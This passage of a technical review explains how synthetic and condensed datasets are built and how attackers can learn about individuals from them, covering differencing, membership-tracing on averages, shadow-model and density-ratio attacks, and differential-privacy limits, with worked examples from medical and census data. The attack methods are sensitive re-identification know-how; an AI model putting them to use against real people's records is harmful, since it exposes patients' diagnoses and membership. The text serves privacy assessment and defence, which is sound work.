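# Privacy risks of releasing synthetic or condensed versions of sensitive datasets

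## How synthetic and condensed datasets are made, and what an attacker can learn from them

Organisations that hold sensitive records, such as hospitals, census offices and banks, often publish artificial data that resemble the real records, so that outsiders can work without seeing the originals. A well-documented example is the Simulacrum, a free, publicly downloadable imitation of England's national cancer registry. The registry covers over 98% of the people diagnosed and treated with cancer in England, according to *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* (Kafatos, Levy and colleagues, 2025). Health Data Insight, the social enterprise that built the Simulacrum, says on its website that the data contain no real patient information and so cannot identify a real person. The latest version has 1,871,605 artificial patients with diagnoses from 2016 to 2019, according to Health Data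 Insight's *Available data*. It gives each patient's age, sex, ethnicity, tumour site and stage, treatment, and whether they died.

According to Health Data Insight's *Synthetic data generation method*, the company starts from registry records without names, addresses or dates of birth. It works out which characteristics go together, such as age and type of cancer, and uses them to sort patients into groups of at least 50. It then creates each artificial patient by drawing values at random from summaries of these groups, which it calls data cubes. Artificial patients with rare cancers may look unrealistic, and Health Data Insight's *Background* says that results become more approximate as queries become more complex. The intended use allows for this because researchers write their code on the artificial patients, and staff with clearance then run it on the registry. Kafatos and colleagues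 counted 18 projects that worked this way, which took an average of 2.3 months from the start of coding to the release of results.

Health Data Insight also argues that random sampling makes the procedure impossible to reverse. Sampling alone cannot do that, since a model that had stored a patient's whole record could reproduce it by random sampling. Any protection the Simulacrum gives must therefore come mostly from the grouping. Publishers of artificial records often confuse the claim that no row is a copy of a patient with the claim that nobody can learn anything about a patient from the rows. Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, has adopted a commercial product that generates artificial records. *Cedars-Sinai embraces synthetic data for faster research*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the product's output as "fully anonymous" and entirely artificial, but entirely artificial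 data may not be anonymous.

### Fitting a generator and drawing from it

Synthetic data are artificial records that software draws from a generator, a model fitted to real records. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) describes two stages. In training, the software adjusts the generator's parameters until they represent the patterns in a table of people's records. In sampling, it draws as many new rows from the generator as the user wants. Only training uses the real records, so anything an attacker learns about a real person must have passed through the generator's parameters.

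Marginal-based generators store marginals, which are tables of counts for one column or a few columns taken together. One such count might be the number of women in the data who live in the United States. A single table over all columns would be too large to be practical because its size grows exponentially with the number of columns (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, *Synthetic Tabular Data*, 2025). Twenty columns with ten values each make 10²⁰ combinations, nearly all of them empty. The generator instead keeps a few small tables that capture the strongest correlations and links them in a graph. It then fills in each artificial row one column at a time, drawing each value based on those already chosen. The Simulacrum's generator, a Bayesian network, is of this type.

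The other families of generators store what they learn in the weights of neural networks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One turns random noise into rows, and the other scores each row as real or fake. Cormode and colleagues note that this training is unstable, and that GANs sometimes fail to reproduce even the counts of a single column. Diffusion models train more steadily. The software adds noise to real rows in small steps and trains a network to undo each step, then generates a row by starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly. TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, preserves the statistics of the original far better than CTGAN, the standard GAN for tables. Language models can also generate rows. GReaT, for example, writes each row as text, trains an existing language model further on these texts, and has the model write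 more of them. A large network can store particular rows as well as general patterns, which a small set of counts has less capacity to do, although a count of one still describes a single person.

SMOTE, a much simpler method, shows how synthetic data that closely resembles real data can expose it. It adds records to rare classes in a dataset by taking a real record $p$, picking one of its nearest neighbours $q$, and outputting $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)q$, a point on the line between them, with $\alpha$ random between 0 and 1. If the two records are very similar, every point on that line is nearly a copy of both.

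Some artificial records come from hand-written rules rather than a model fitted to data. Synthea, an open-source simulator, uses such rules to simulate invented patients from birth to death. Brown University's *SyntheticRI 2026* offers Synthea records for a made-up population of Rhode Island, with no real patient data in them. A hand-written simulator that never reads an individual's record cannot reveal who was in a dataset. Its output and a fitted generator's output are both called "synthetic", so readers cannot judge privacy risk from that label alone.

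### Condensing a training set

Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, was developed to reduce the computation needed to train models. It produces a very small artificial training set from which a model learns nearly as much as it would from the full dataset. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. A common condensed version has ten images per class, or 100 in total.

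Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*, write the task as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{Z}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell\big(g_{\theta(Z)}(x),\,y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(Z)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Z}\,\ell\big(g_{\theta}(x),\,y\big)$$

$D$ is the real dataset and $Z$ is the condensed one, with far fewer records. The neural network $g$ has weights $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures its error on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. The inner problem, on the right, trains a network on $Z$ alone. The outer problem changes $Z$ until that network does well on $D$. Every pixel of a condensed image is a free variable, so the image need not look like a photograph.

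Solving this directly takes a lot of computation, because each small change to $Z$ requires another training run. Most methods instead use an objective that takes less computation, adjusting $Z$ until it has the same effect on a network as $D$ does. They differ in which effect they compare.

- Gradient matching feeds a network a batch of real images and a batch of condensed ones, and compares the gradients, that is, the directions in which each batch would push the weights.
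- Distribution matching skips the training of the network. It passes both sets through networks with random weights, averages the resulting feature vectors for each set, and moves the condensed images until the two averages agree.
- Trajectory matching trains networks on the real data, saves their weights at intervals, and then shapes $Z$ so that a short run on it carries a network from one saved point to a later one.

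*A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (Chen and Selvan, 2025) treats all of these methods as ways to approximate a distribution with a few points, using different measures of the distance between the two.

Distribution matching can be solved by hand in one case. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) show in *Privacy for Free* that if the networks are linear and the condensed set has a single record, the best record is the average of the real ones. An average of the 5,000 training photographs in a CIFAR-10 class reveals very little about any one of them. Real methods produce more than one image per class, though, and Zhao and Zhang (2025) point out in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* that the optimisation may start from random noise or from real images, which can come from the private dataset itself.

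At 100 images, condensed sets still fall far short of the aim of teaching a model nearly as much as the real data. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 at that size, using ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. Distribution matching gave 38% accuracy on unseen images, gradient matching 42%, trajectory matching 46 to 49%, and the paper's own method 54.5%. Zhao and Zhang's ResNet-18 models, trained on nearly all the real images, averaged 94.8%. A data holder who wants a condensed set to produce a useful model will usually have to publish more than 100 images.

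A coreset is also a small stand-in for a large training set, but its members are real records. A scoring rule ranks the original records, for example by how often a network learns an image and then forgets it during training, and the holder keeps the top $k$. At 100 images, coresets do worse than matching. Ten random photographs per class gave 25% in the same comparison, and a better selection rule gave 28%. Publishing a coreset releases the real records of the people in it, and the scoring can also favor unusual records. Zhao and Zhang gave some training images wrong labels and selected 20,000 images in two ways. Random selection kept roughly 40% of the mislabelled images, and the forgetting rule kept 74%.

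Researchers disagree about how much safer condensation is. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) credits condensed patient records with "inherent, albeit informal" privacy protection because each record blends data from many patients. Zheng and colleagues hold that condensation does not by itself guarantee privacy. The two positions are close, since blending does dilute each patient's data, but none of the three matching objectives limits how much weight one patient can have in the blend.

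### What an attacker may be after

Membership inference means deciding whether a known person's record was in the original data. The attacker already has the record, or enough of it to check. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. For example, being in an HIV clinic's dataset reveals a diagnosis. Dong and colleagues give a milder example, in which finding someone's face in a shop's training images reveals that they visited the shop.

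In attribute inference, an attacker uses the release and the known fields of a person's record to deduce an unknown one. The known fields are usually quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex or postcode, which an attacker can find in public registers or on social media. An employer who knew these details about an employee might work out from a hospital's release that she takes medication for psychosis.

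Reconstruction means recovering whole or partial records, so that an attacker could learn a patient's medical history or see their face from the released data. Papers differ on how to separate reconstruction from attribute inference. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, use both names for the task of filling in all of a person's hidden columns from their quasi-identifiers. Ganev and De Cristofaro use "reconstruction" only for the recovery of entire training records. Golob and colleagues also call reconstruction more consequential than membership inference, because an attacker who tests for membership must already know what the record contains. That is fair for a census, where everybody is a member, but less convincing for the HIV clinic, where membership itself can reveal a diagnosis.

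### What the attacker holds

How much an attacker can learn depends on what they start with. *Finding Connections* (2026) distinguishes three settings in which only data are released. A "no-box" attacker has one published synthetic dataset and the layout of its tables. A "calibrated" no-box attacker also has auxiliary data, meaning records from the same or a similar population. These help the attacker judge whether a record fits the release well because it was in the original dataset or simply because it is common. A "shadow-box" attacker also knows the algorithm, and can run copies of the release process, called shadow models, on data of known membership to learn how membership affects the output.

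An attacker may also have access to the generator. Black-box access lets them draw as many samples as they like, and white-box access gives them the generator's parameters. A condensed dataset may have no generator. Dong and colleagues assume an attacker who has the condensed set, a model trained on it, knowledge of the underlying distribution, and unlimited computing power to make shadow copies.

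*Finding Connections* treats the no-box attacker as the realistic one for databases of linked tables, and argues that a publisher can easily defeat shadow models by keeping the implementation secret. This seems too optimistic as a general rule. Health Data Insight explains its method publicly, and some of the data cubes underlying the first version of the Simulacrum were also published. Ganev and De Cristofaro also describe a change in commercial products. Between 2018 and 2022, vendors typically used a model to produce one dataset and then discarded it. Vendors now tend to keep the model running so that customers can query it through an interface, which gives every customer black-box access.

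Cormode and colleagues describe the strongest attacker as one who knows every other record in the original data, but not whether the target's record is included. Hardly anyone knows this much, but the assumption is useful because a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

### How to count an attacker's successes

Suppose a tester runs two membership attacks on 10,000 people who were in the original data and 10,000 who were not. The tester uses a broad attack that readily labels people as members and a cautious one that does so only when the evidence is very strong.

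| | Broad attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members it identifies (true positive rate) | 6,000 (60%) | 200 (2%) |
| Non-members it accuses (false positive rate) | 4,000 (40%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Correct answers overall | 60% | 50.95% |
| Attack advantage | 20% | 1.9% |
| Accusations that are right | 60% | 95% |

Attack advantage measures how much better an attack does than guessing, and is twice the amount by which its success rate exceeds 50%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it also equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The broad attack has ten times the advantage of the cautious one, but each of its accusations is only weak evidence of membership, while the cautious attack exposes 200 people with near certainty. For this reason, researchers now prefer to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, often 0.1%.

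Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high. Outside a test, non-members usually outnumber members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the cautious attack wrongly flags 990 people for every 200 members it correctly identifies.

Averages over many people also mislead because the risk is uneven, so Zhao and Zhang measure it on the records they expect to be most exposed. They plant 500 images with wrong labels as canaries, records whose only purpose is to test whether the release reveals them. They train 32 shadow models, with each canary in the training data of 16. Across all canaries, this gives 8,000 trials in which the canary was absent, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to eight trials in which it was wrongly judged present.

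Attribute inference needs a different score because plain accuracy gives high scores to obvious guesses. If 950 of 1,000 patients are HIV-negative, guessing "negative" for everyone is right 95% of the time, even without a release. Golob and colleagues weight each correct guess by the rarity of the value, so the 950 common cases together count as much as the 50 rare ones, and guessing "negative" for everyone scores 50 out of 100. They also run every attack on people from the same population whose records the generator never saw. If the attack does equally well on them, it has exploited a general pattern, but if it does better on people whose records the generator did see, the generator has retained information about those particular people.

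### The limit that differential privacy sets

A tester can only report on the attacks that someone has tried. Differential privacy is a promise about all of them, which a publisher makes before the release. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces a release. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible releases,

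$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Epsilon and delta set the strength of the differential privacy guarantee, with smaller values making it stronger. If both were zero, no single record could affect the release. Publishers usually obtain the guarantee by adding calibrated random noise while they fit the generator. Under the post-processing rule, nothing computed only from a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee, so a user can draw unlimited rows from such a generator without further loss of privacy.

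The limit on membership inference follows in a few lines. Let $D$ contain the target's record and let $D'$ be the same data without it. The attacker has some rule, however clever, that examines the release and answers "member" or "not a member". Put every release that leads to the answer "member" into the set $S$. Then $\Pr[M(D)\in S]$ is the chance of a correct accusation, the true positive rate, and $\Pr[M(D')\in S]$ is the chance of a false one, the false positive rate. The definition becomes

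$$\text{true positive rate}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false positive rate}+\delta.$$

More computing power, or more auxiliary data, can only change the attacker's choice of $S$, and the inequality holds for every $S$.

How much the inequality rules out depends heavily on epsilon. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a delta of 0.00001, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members when $\varepsilon=1$, 2% when $\varepsilon=3$, or 15% when $\varepsilon=5$. At $\varepsilon=7$ the right-hand side exceeds 100%, so the inequality rules out nothing at that false positive rate.

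Testers also use the inequality in reverse. Cormode and colleagues explain that the measured rates of a successful attack give a lower limit on epsilon, roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. This limit is 3.0 for the cautious attack in the table and 0.41 for the broad one. If a publisher had promised $\varepsilon=1$, the broad attack's result would be consistent with that promise, but the cautious attack's result would show that the publisher had broken it, provided its rates held up on repetition.

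The same reasoning covers a guess at a missing attribute. Let $S$ contain the releases that lead the attacker to guess a woman's diagnosis correctly. The chance of a correct guess is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would have been if the publisher had left her record out, plus $\delta$. The inequality does not prevent a good guess that the attacker could have made without her record, using her age, her postcode and what the release shows about people like her.

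## Why a small or artificial dataset can still expose a person

The usual argument for publishing artificial data is that it cannot expose anyone, because no released record belongs to a real person and the release is far smaller than the original data, too small to hold everyone's secrets. Synthetic data can have any number of rows, so in that case the claim about size applies to the generator.

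A dataset can expose a person even if it is small and none of its records are real. An attacker cannot find a patient's row in a release of artificial records, but her row may have changed the records that the publisher released, and an attacker can look for that change. A small release cannot hold everything about everyone, but it may hold one fact about her. The clearest examples are releases that expose people even though they contain only totals and averages.

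### Two totals that reveal one value

Suppose a company publishes the total monthly payroll of each department. The legal department's total is £61,000 in March and £56,200 in April. Anyone who knows that one solicitor left in between, and that nobody else's pay changed, can subtract one total from the other and learn that she earned £4,800 a month, even though each total combines the pay of many people.

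A differencing attack compares published statistics to work out one person's data. It works on counts as well as totals. If 38 of a clinic's patients have hepatitis C, 37 of them are under 90, and the clinic has only one patient aged 90 or over, that patient has hepatitis C. An average is no safer than a total, because an attacker who knows the headcount can multiply the average by it to get the total.

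A synthetic dataset that reproduced both counts exactly would reveal the same secret. Most do not reproduce them exactly, because random sampling shifts each count a little, which hides a difference of one. But a person's record affects every column of a table, and an attacker can combine effects that are too small to detect individually.

### Tracing a person through plain averages

Suppose a dataset records 10,000 yes/no attributes for each of 1,000 people. Half of the population has each attribute, and the attributes are independent. The publisher releases only the share of the 1,000 people who have each attribute. An attacker knows a woman's 10,000 answers and wants to know whether she is in the dataset.

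If she was, her answer pulled each mean towards her by 0.0005. Chance alone typically moves a mean by 0.016, about 30 times as much, so no single column gives her away. But chance moves the means towards her answers in some columns and away in others, whereas her own pull is always towards them. The attacker therefore computes

$$T=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(y_j-\tfrac12\right)\left(\bar{x}_j-\tfrac12\right),$$

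where $y_j$ is her answer in column $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ is the released mean, and $d$ is the number of columns. A term is positive when the mean leans towards her answer.

If she was not among the $n$ people in the data, her answers are independent of the means, so the terms average zero. The first factor is always plus or minus ½, and the second has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so each term has a standard deviation of $1/(4\sqrt{n})$. Adding $d$ independent terms multiplies this by $\sqrt{d}$, which gives $\tfrac14\sqrt{d/n}$.

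If she was in the data, a fraction $1/n$ of every mean is her own answer. This adds $\tfrac1n(y_j-\tfrac12)^2=1/(4n)$ to each term, and $d/(4n)$ to the sum, while the spread hardly changes. The distance between members and non-members, in standard deviations, is therefore

$$\frac{d/(4n)}{\tfrac14\sqrt{d/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}=\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2.$$

To wrongly flag only 1 in 1,000 non-members, the attacker sets the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the non-members' average. The members' average is just above this threshold, so the attack identifies about 53% of members.

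The release is about 1% of the size of the original table, yet it reveals the membership of about 530 people. Each mean can be stored as a count between 0 and 1,000, which takes 10 bits, so all 10,000 means take 100,000 bits, the same as ten people's rows. The original table takes 10 million bits.

The attack is much weaker when the data has fewer columns. With 100 columns instead of 10,000, the gap shrinks to 0.3 standard deviations and the attack identifies only 0.3% of members. A short table of averages about a large group is safe from this attack.

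### From DNA mixtures to a general theory

The attack comes from forensic genetics. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for telling whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that many people left. It uses SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each SNP, the method measures whether the suspect is closer to the mixture or to a reference population of similar ancestry, then adds up the results over the whole genome. The researchers tested it on laboratory mixtures of DNA from known people. In mixtures with more than 40 contributors, it identified every contributor and flagged nobody else, even where each person had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. Cutting the number of SNPs from about 500,000 to 50,000 made no visible difference. In two-person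 mixtures, the method also flagged contributors' relatives, so a mother's genome could reveal that her son was present.

A table of averages can reveal whether a particular person's DNA data is included, just as a laboratory mixture of DNA can. Medical geneticists had been publishing the frequency of each SNP among their patients, partly because they thought such summaries hid the individuals. Homer and colleagues warned that they did not, and two large research funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, restricted access to the frequencies.

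Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, showed that the power of such an attack depends on the number of independent SNPs divided by the number of people, the same ratio as in the worked example. Their formula also gives 53% for a ratio of 10. The worked example assumed that the attacker knew the exact population frequencies. An attacker who had to estimate them from another 1,000 people would have half the effective ratio and, by the same formula, would find about 20% of members. With no reference data, the attacker would have almost no power.

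The theory also shows that the risk can be small when a study is large. The human genome has roughly 50,000 independent SNPs, so the ratio of SNPs to participants in a study of a million people is 0.05. At that ratio, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members correctly identifies only about 0.2% of members. *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies* (Bacanu, 2017) argues that large modern studies are unlikely to threaten anyone's privacy in this way. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) adds that the original test is hard to calibrate, because non-members' scores depend on how well the reference population matches. The attacker also needs the target's genome, which already reveals a good deal about that person. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* reports that the NIH reopened access to most summary results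 in 2019, but it also describes a variant of the attack that detects rare stretches of DNA without a target's genome.

The argument so far assumes exact averages, but a synthetic dataset gives only approximate ones. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, describes an attack that works with approximate averages. The attacker compares how closely the released averages match the target with how closely they match one random outsider. The attack does not depend on how the publisher produced the averages, so it applies to any release from which a reader can compute approximate averages, including a synthetic dataset.

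This generality requires more columns. Ignoring constants, the attack on exact averages over $n$ people needs about $n$ columns, and the attack on very inaccurate ones needs about $n^2$. For an intermediate error $\alpha$, an attacker with enough reference data needs about $\alpha^2n^2$ columns and can trace about $1/\alpha^2$ people. With 1,000 people and an error of 0.1, the attacker needs roughly 10,000 columns and can trace roughly 100 people.

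A publisher could release averages accurate to within about $\alpha$ by picking about $1/\alpha^2$ people at random and publishing their real records. Given enough columns, any method of releasing averages this accurate lets an attacker trace nearly as many people as that sample would expose. Dwork and colleagues note that people often defend weak protection by saying it would hurt only a few. They reply that if this is acceptable, publishing a random sample would be enough.

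The result holds only if the publisher does not know the population averages beforehand. A publisher who knew them could release them instead and expose nobody. In the worked example, the population average is one half in every column, and the attack relies entirely on how far the released means differ from it. Those differences depend on who happened to be in the data, and they don't help a researcher learn about the population. The publisher releases them anyway because it has only the sample and cannot tell how much of each average is due to chance.

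### What counting bits can rule out

A release with 1% of the original's bits can leak at most 1% of the data in total, so nobody could rebuild the 10-million-bit table of the worked example from 100,000 bits of averages. But this limit does not restrict whose information leaks. The same 100,000 bits could hold ten complete rows or 100 bits about each of the 1,000 people. A diagnosis takes one bit, so a list of everyone's HIV status would take 1,000 bits, or 0.01% of the original.

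Under suitable definitions of leakage, a release that leaks $k$ bits can multiply the probability of a correct guess by at most $2^k$ (reviewed in Smith, 2017, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*). Ten bits can therefore be enough to turn a one-in-a-thousand guess into near certainty, so a limit of 100,000 bits does not protect any particular person.

By this measure, condensed datasets have plenty of room to store information about individual records. A 100-image condensed version of CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values per image. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the whole set takes up about 9.8 million bits, or nearly 200 for each of the 50,000 original photographs. Condensation may use very little of that space to record individual photographs, but the set's small size does not guarantee this.

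Low average leakage can also hide the exposure of a few people. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, "condensed" CIFAR-10 by keeping a random 1% of the training images. They trained a model on those images and measured an attack advantage of only 1.6% averaged across the whole dataset, because the other 99% had no influence on the model. They also point out that a ratio of 1.22 between true and false positive rates, which looks harmless, can hide the complete exposure of a tenth of the people. For example, an attacker who correctly tells whether each person in that tenth was in the training data, and guesses at random for everyone else, would have a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 45%.

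Differential privacy limits how much a release can reveal about each person. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) proves that the standard definition is equivalent to a limit on the information that the output carries about any single entry. The output can therefore carry a lot of information about the dataset as a whole, provided that no one person accounts for much of it.

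### Why usefulness and exposure meet in outliers

In the worked example everyone runs the same risk, because every attribute splits the population in half. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, work out what happens when people differ. For independent attributes, they give each person a leakage score,

$$m^*=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(y_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

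where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the population mean and standard deviation of attribute $j$. The best possible attack on the averages separates the cases where this person is in the data from those where they are not by $\sqrt{m^*}$ standard deviations. Averaged over the population, the score is $d/n$, as before, but it is much higher for unusual people. If 1% of the population has an attribute, having it adds 99 to the sum and lacking it adds 0.01.

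Suppose a hospital releases averages for 1,000 patients and 1,000 rare attributes, each of which affects 1% of the population. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the formula gives these chances of detection:

| Rare attributes the patient has | Chance that the attack finds them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 (typical) | 1.8% |
| 40 | 14% |
| 100 | 52% |

The sickest patients are the easiest to trace, and a patient with none of the attributes is practically invisible.

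Researchers often want the data specifically to study unusual patients, such as those with a rare cancer or a side effect that appears only when someone takes two particular drugs. If three people in the data show a pattern, a release that preserves the pattern also preserves information about those three. A publisher can blur the pattern by grouping patients, as Health Data Insight does, but this makes the data less realistic for rare cancers.

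Carlini and colleagues tested condensation on an extreme case. They removed all but one image from one class of CIFAR-10, and made a second dataset with two images left in that class. They condensed both many times by distribution matching and trained models on the results. An attacker could tell every time which dataset a model came from, because the condensed images for that class had only one or two originals to represent.

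### Compression, generalisation and privacy

Much of the confusion comes from treating compression, generalisation and privacy as one property. Compression means the output is much smaller than the data. Generalisation means what holds in the data also holds in the population. Privacy means the output depends very little on any one person's data. Dataset condensation aims for compression and generalisation, and Chen and Selvan treat privacy as an additional objective.

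Compression helps generalisation. A rule that depends on only 10 of 1,000 records and fits the other 990 has in effect passed a test on 990 people whose data it never used. But it may expose the other 10 people. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes with a flat boundary, needs only $d+1$ records to fix the boundary for data with $d$ attributes, and those are real records. Smith proves that selecting 10 records out of 1,000 in this way reveals at most 78 bits about the people left out, but no such limit applies to the 10 people whose records are kept.

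*Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2016) proves that a method can generalise robustly without being differentially private. Its example is learning a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as the age above which a drug stops working. A learner can do this well by keeping a single record near the cutoff, but publishing that record reveals one patient's exact age. The result generalises however anyone analyses it afterwards. The paper also shows that no differentially private method can usefully learn a cutoff of this kind.

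Ordinary generalisation is weaker still, since a learner can satisfy it while hiding its entire training set in its output. Smith gives the example of an average that accurately estimates the population average but encodes the whole dataset in its last decimal places. Even without this trick, the means in the worked example expose half of the people whose data was averaged, although they lie within about 0.016 of the population means and take up 1% of the space.

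Smith reviews proofs that a differentially private analysis with small epsilon and delta cannot overfit, meaning that it cannot find patterns that exist only in its sample. A differentially private generator can produce any number of rows, so privacy does not require compression.

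## Detecting whether a person's record was in the original data

The attack on published averages works because a person's record pulls each average towards her own values. Her record also influences a generator fitted to it, in a way that depends on the generator's design, though random sampling makes that influence harder to detect. To look for it in synthetic data, a membership attacker needs the published records, the target's own record, and some estimate of what the release would have looked like without her. The main attacks differ mostly in how they make this estimate.

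### Shadow modelling

One way to learn what a release looks like with and without someone is to make many of each. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, applied this idea to tables. Their attacker knows the generator's training algorithm and the sizes of the original dataset and the release, and holds 10,000 auxiliary records. To find out about one target, the attacker:

1. draws 1,000 auxiliary records at random, trains a shadow model on them and samples synthetic datasets from it;
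2. adds the target's record to the same 1,000, trains again and samples again;
3. repeats both steps with fresh draws (the experiments used ten shadow models);
4. reduces each synthetic dataset to a list of features, such as the average of each column, the count of each value, or the correlations between pairs of columns;
5. trains a classifier to tell from the features whether the model behind a dataset had seen the target.

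The attacker then computes the same features for the real release, and the classifier returns a guess: member or non-member.

Stadler and colleagues score a release by its privacy gain, which is 1 minus the attacker's advantage against the synthetic data. The 1 is the advantage of an attacker who has the original records and can look the target up. A gain of 1 means the attacker does no better than guessing, and a gain of 0 means releasing the originals would have been no worse for the target. At a gain of 0.3, the attacker is right 85% of the time.

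The main experiment tested three generators without differential privacy: a simple one that draws each column independently from its own counts, a Bayesian network, and CTGAN. The data came from Adult (a sample of the 1994 US census) and Texas hospital discharge records. Each original dataset and each release had 1,000 records. The researchers selected five random people and five outliers, such as patients with extremely high charges, from each source.

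The random targets had gains close to 1, while the outliers had much lower gains. In the Texas data, four of the five outliers had average gains below 0.8 when the attacker used simple column summaries. For one of them, CTGAN's output gave a gain below 0.005, so the attacker was right more than 99.7% of the time.

It was also hard to predict who would be exposed. Three Texas outliers had privacy gains below 0.3 under CTGAN, while gains for the same group reached 0.77 under the column-by-column generator. On Adult, every target had a gain of at least 0.64 under the column-by-column generator when the attacker used column summaries. When the attacker used correlations instead, the lowest gain fell below 0.32, and it belonged to a different person. That generator does not model correlations, so a publisher who reasoned from its design would have expected this attack to fail.

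### What the protection costs

To compare synthetic data with an older way of disguising records, Stadler and colleagues ran the same attacks on a procedure that NHS England has described. It merges categories, coarsens dates and places, deletes rows with rare values, caps extreme numbers, and makes sure that several people share each combination of demographic details. The procedure protected two of the five Texas outliers well, with privacy gains of at least 0.8, probably because it tended to delete their rows. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. With synthetic data from the Bayesian network, those three had gains of at least 0.48, but the gain for one of the two well-protected patients fell from 1.0 to 0.62.

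The synthetic data was less useful, however. Classifiers that predicted a patient's risk of dying, in five grades, were right 72.2% of the time when trained on 1,000 original records, 70.5% with the NHS procedure and 68.0% with the Bayesian network. Some simple statistics were also badly wrong. The average accommodation charge was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the original data but between $218,000 and $232,000 in the Bayesian network's output.

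Most of that error came from the range of possible values, which a user has to give the generator before training. Stadler and colleagues estimated the ranges from another year's patients, because a range taken from the original data reveals its most extreme patient. When they used the exact ranges instead, the error shrank from $215,000 to $9,000, and the outliers lost much of their protection.

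The researchers conclude that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods, and that its effects are harder to predict. After they fixed flaws in the available code, differentially private generators protected outliers better but reduced accuracy further. The claim about predictability seems better supported, because the comparison of trade-offs used only a handful of outliers, one older procedure and training sets of at most 5,000 records, and later work partly disagrees with it.

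### Finding the people most at risk

Stadler and colleagues picked their outliers by hand. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, replaced this with a score that a data holder can compute from the original table:

$$V_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} d\big(x,x_{(j)}\big)$$

Here $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th closest other record to $x$, and the distance $d$ is 0 for identical records and at most 1. The score is a person's average distance from their $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is typically five. The method treats the people with the highest scores, who are the most isolated, as the most vulnerable.

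The attack that Meeus and colleagues found strongest shows why unusual records are easier to detect. It is a form of shadow modelling whose features are counts of how many synthetic records match the target on random subsets of the target's attributes. Suppose the target is a widowed fisherman and nobody else in the data is both widowed and a fisherman. The original count for that pair is one with him and zero without him, so a generator that stores that count will produce some widowed fishermen in the first case and few or none in the second. For a married office worker, the same count might go from 212 to 213, and sampling noise would hide the difference.

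Selecting targets by this score raised the attack's measured success by an average of 7.2 percentage points over earlier selection methods. Careless target selection can therefore make a release look safer than it is. Testing everyone is rarely feasible, since one record took 1.5 to 6 hours of computing and a dataset of only 1,000 people would have taken up to 250 days. A publisher also cannot solve the problem by deleting the most isolated people. Meeus and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which removing the most vulnerable records made the remaining ones more vulnerable.

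In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) measured the risk to every person in one case, a Bayesian network trained on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a true case than to a false one. Pure guessing gives 50%. The risk was serious for 54 people, with an AUC of at least 80%. It was measurable for 200 people, with an AUC of at least 60%, and that is too many for all of them to be outliers.

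### Comparing two densities

Shadow modelling needs many training runs for every target. DOMIAS, an attack by van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, needs none, and the attacker does not have to know which algorithm the publisher used. It takes the synthetic data, some auxiliary data and the target's record $x$, and computes

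$$A(x)=\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}.$$

$p_G(x)$ is the density of synthetic records around $x$, and $p_R(x)$ is the density of real people around $x$ in the population, which the attacker estimates from the auxiliary data. If the generator has overfitted to a record, it produces too many rows near it, and the ratio $p_G(x)/p_R(x)$ rises above 1. The attacker labels a person a member of the original data if their ratio is above a threshold, such as the median.

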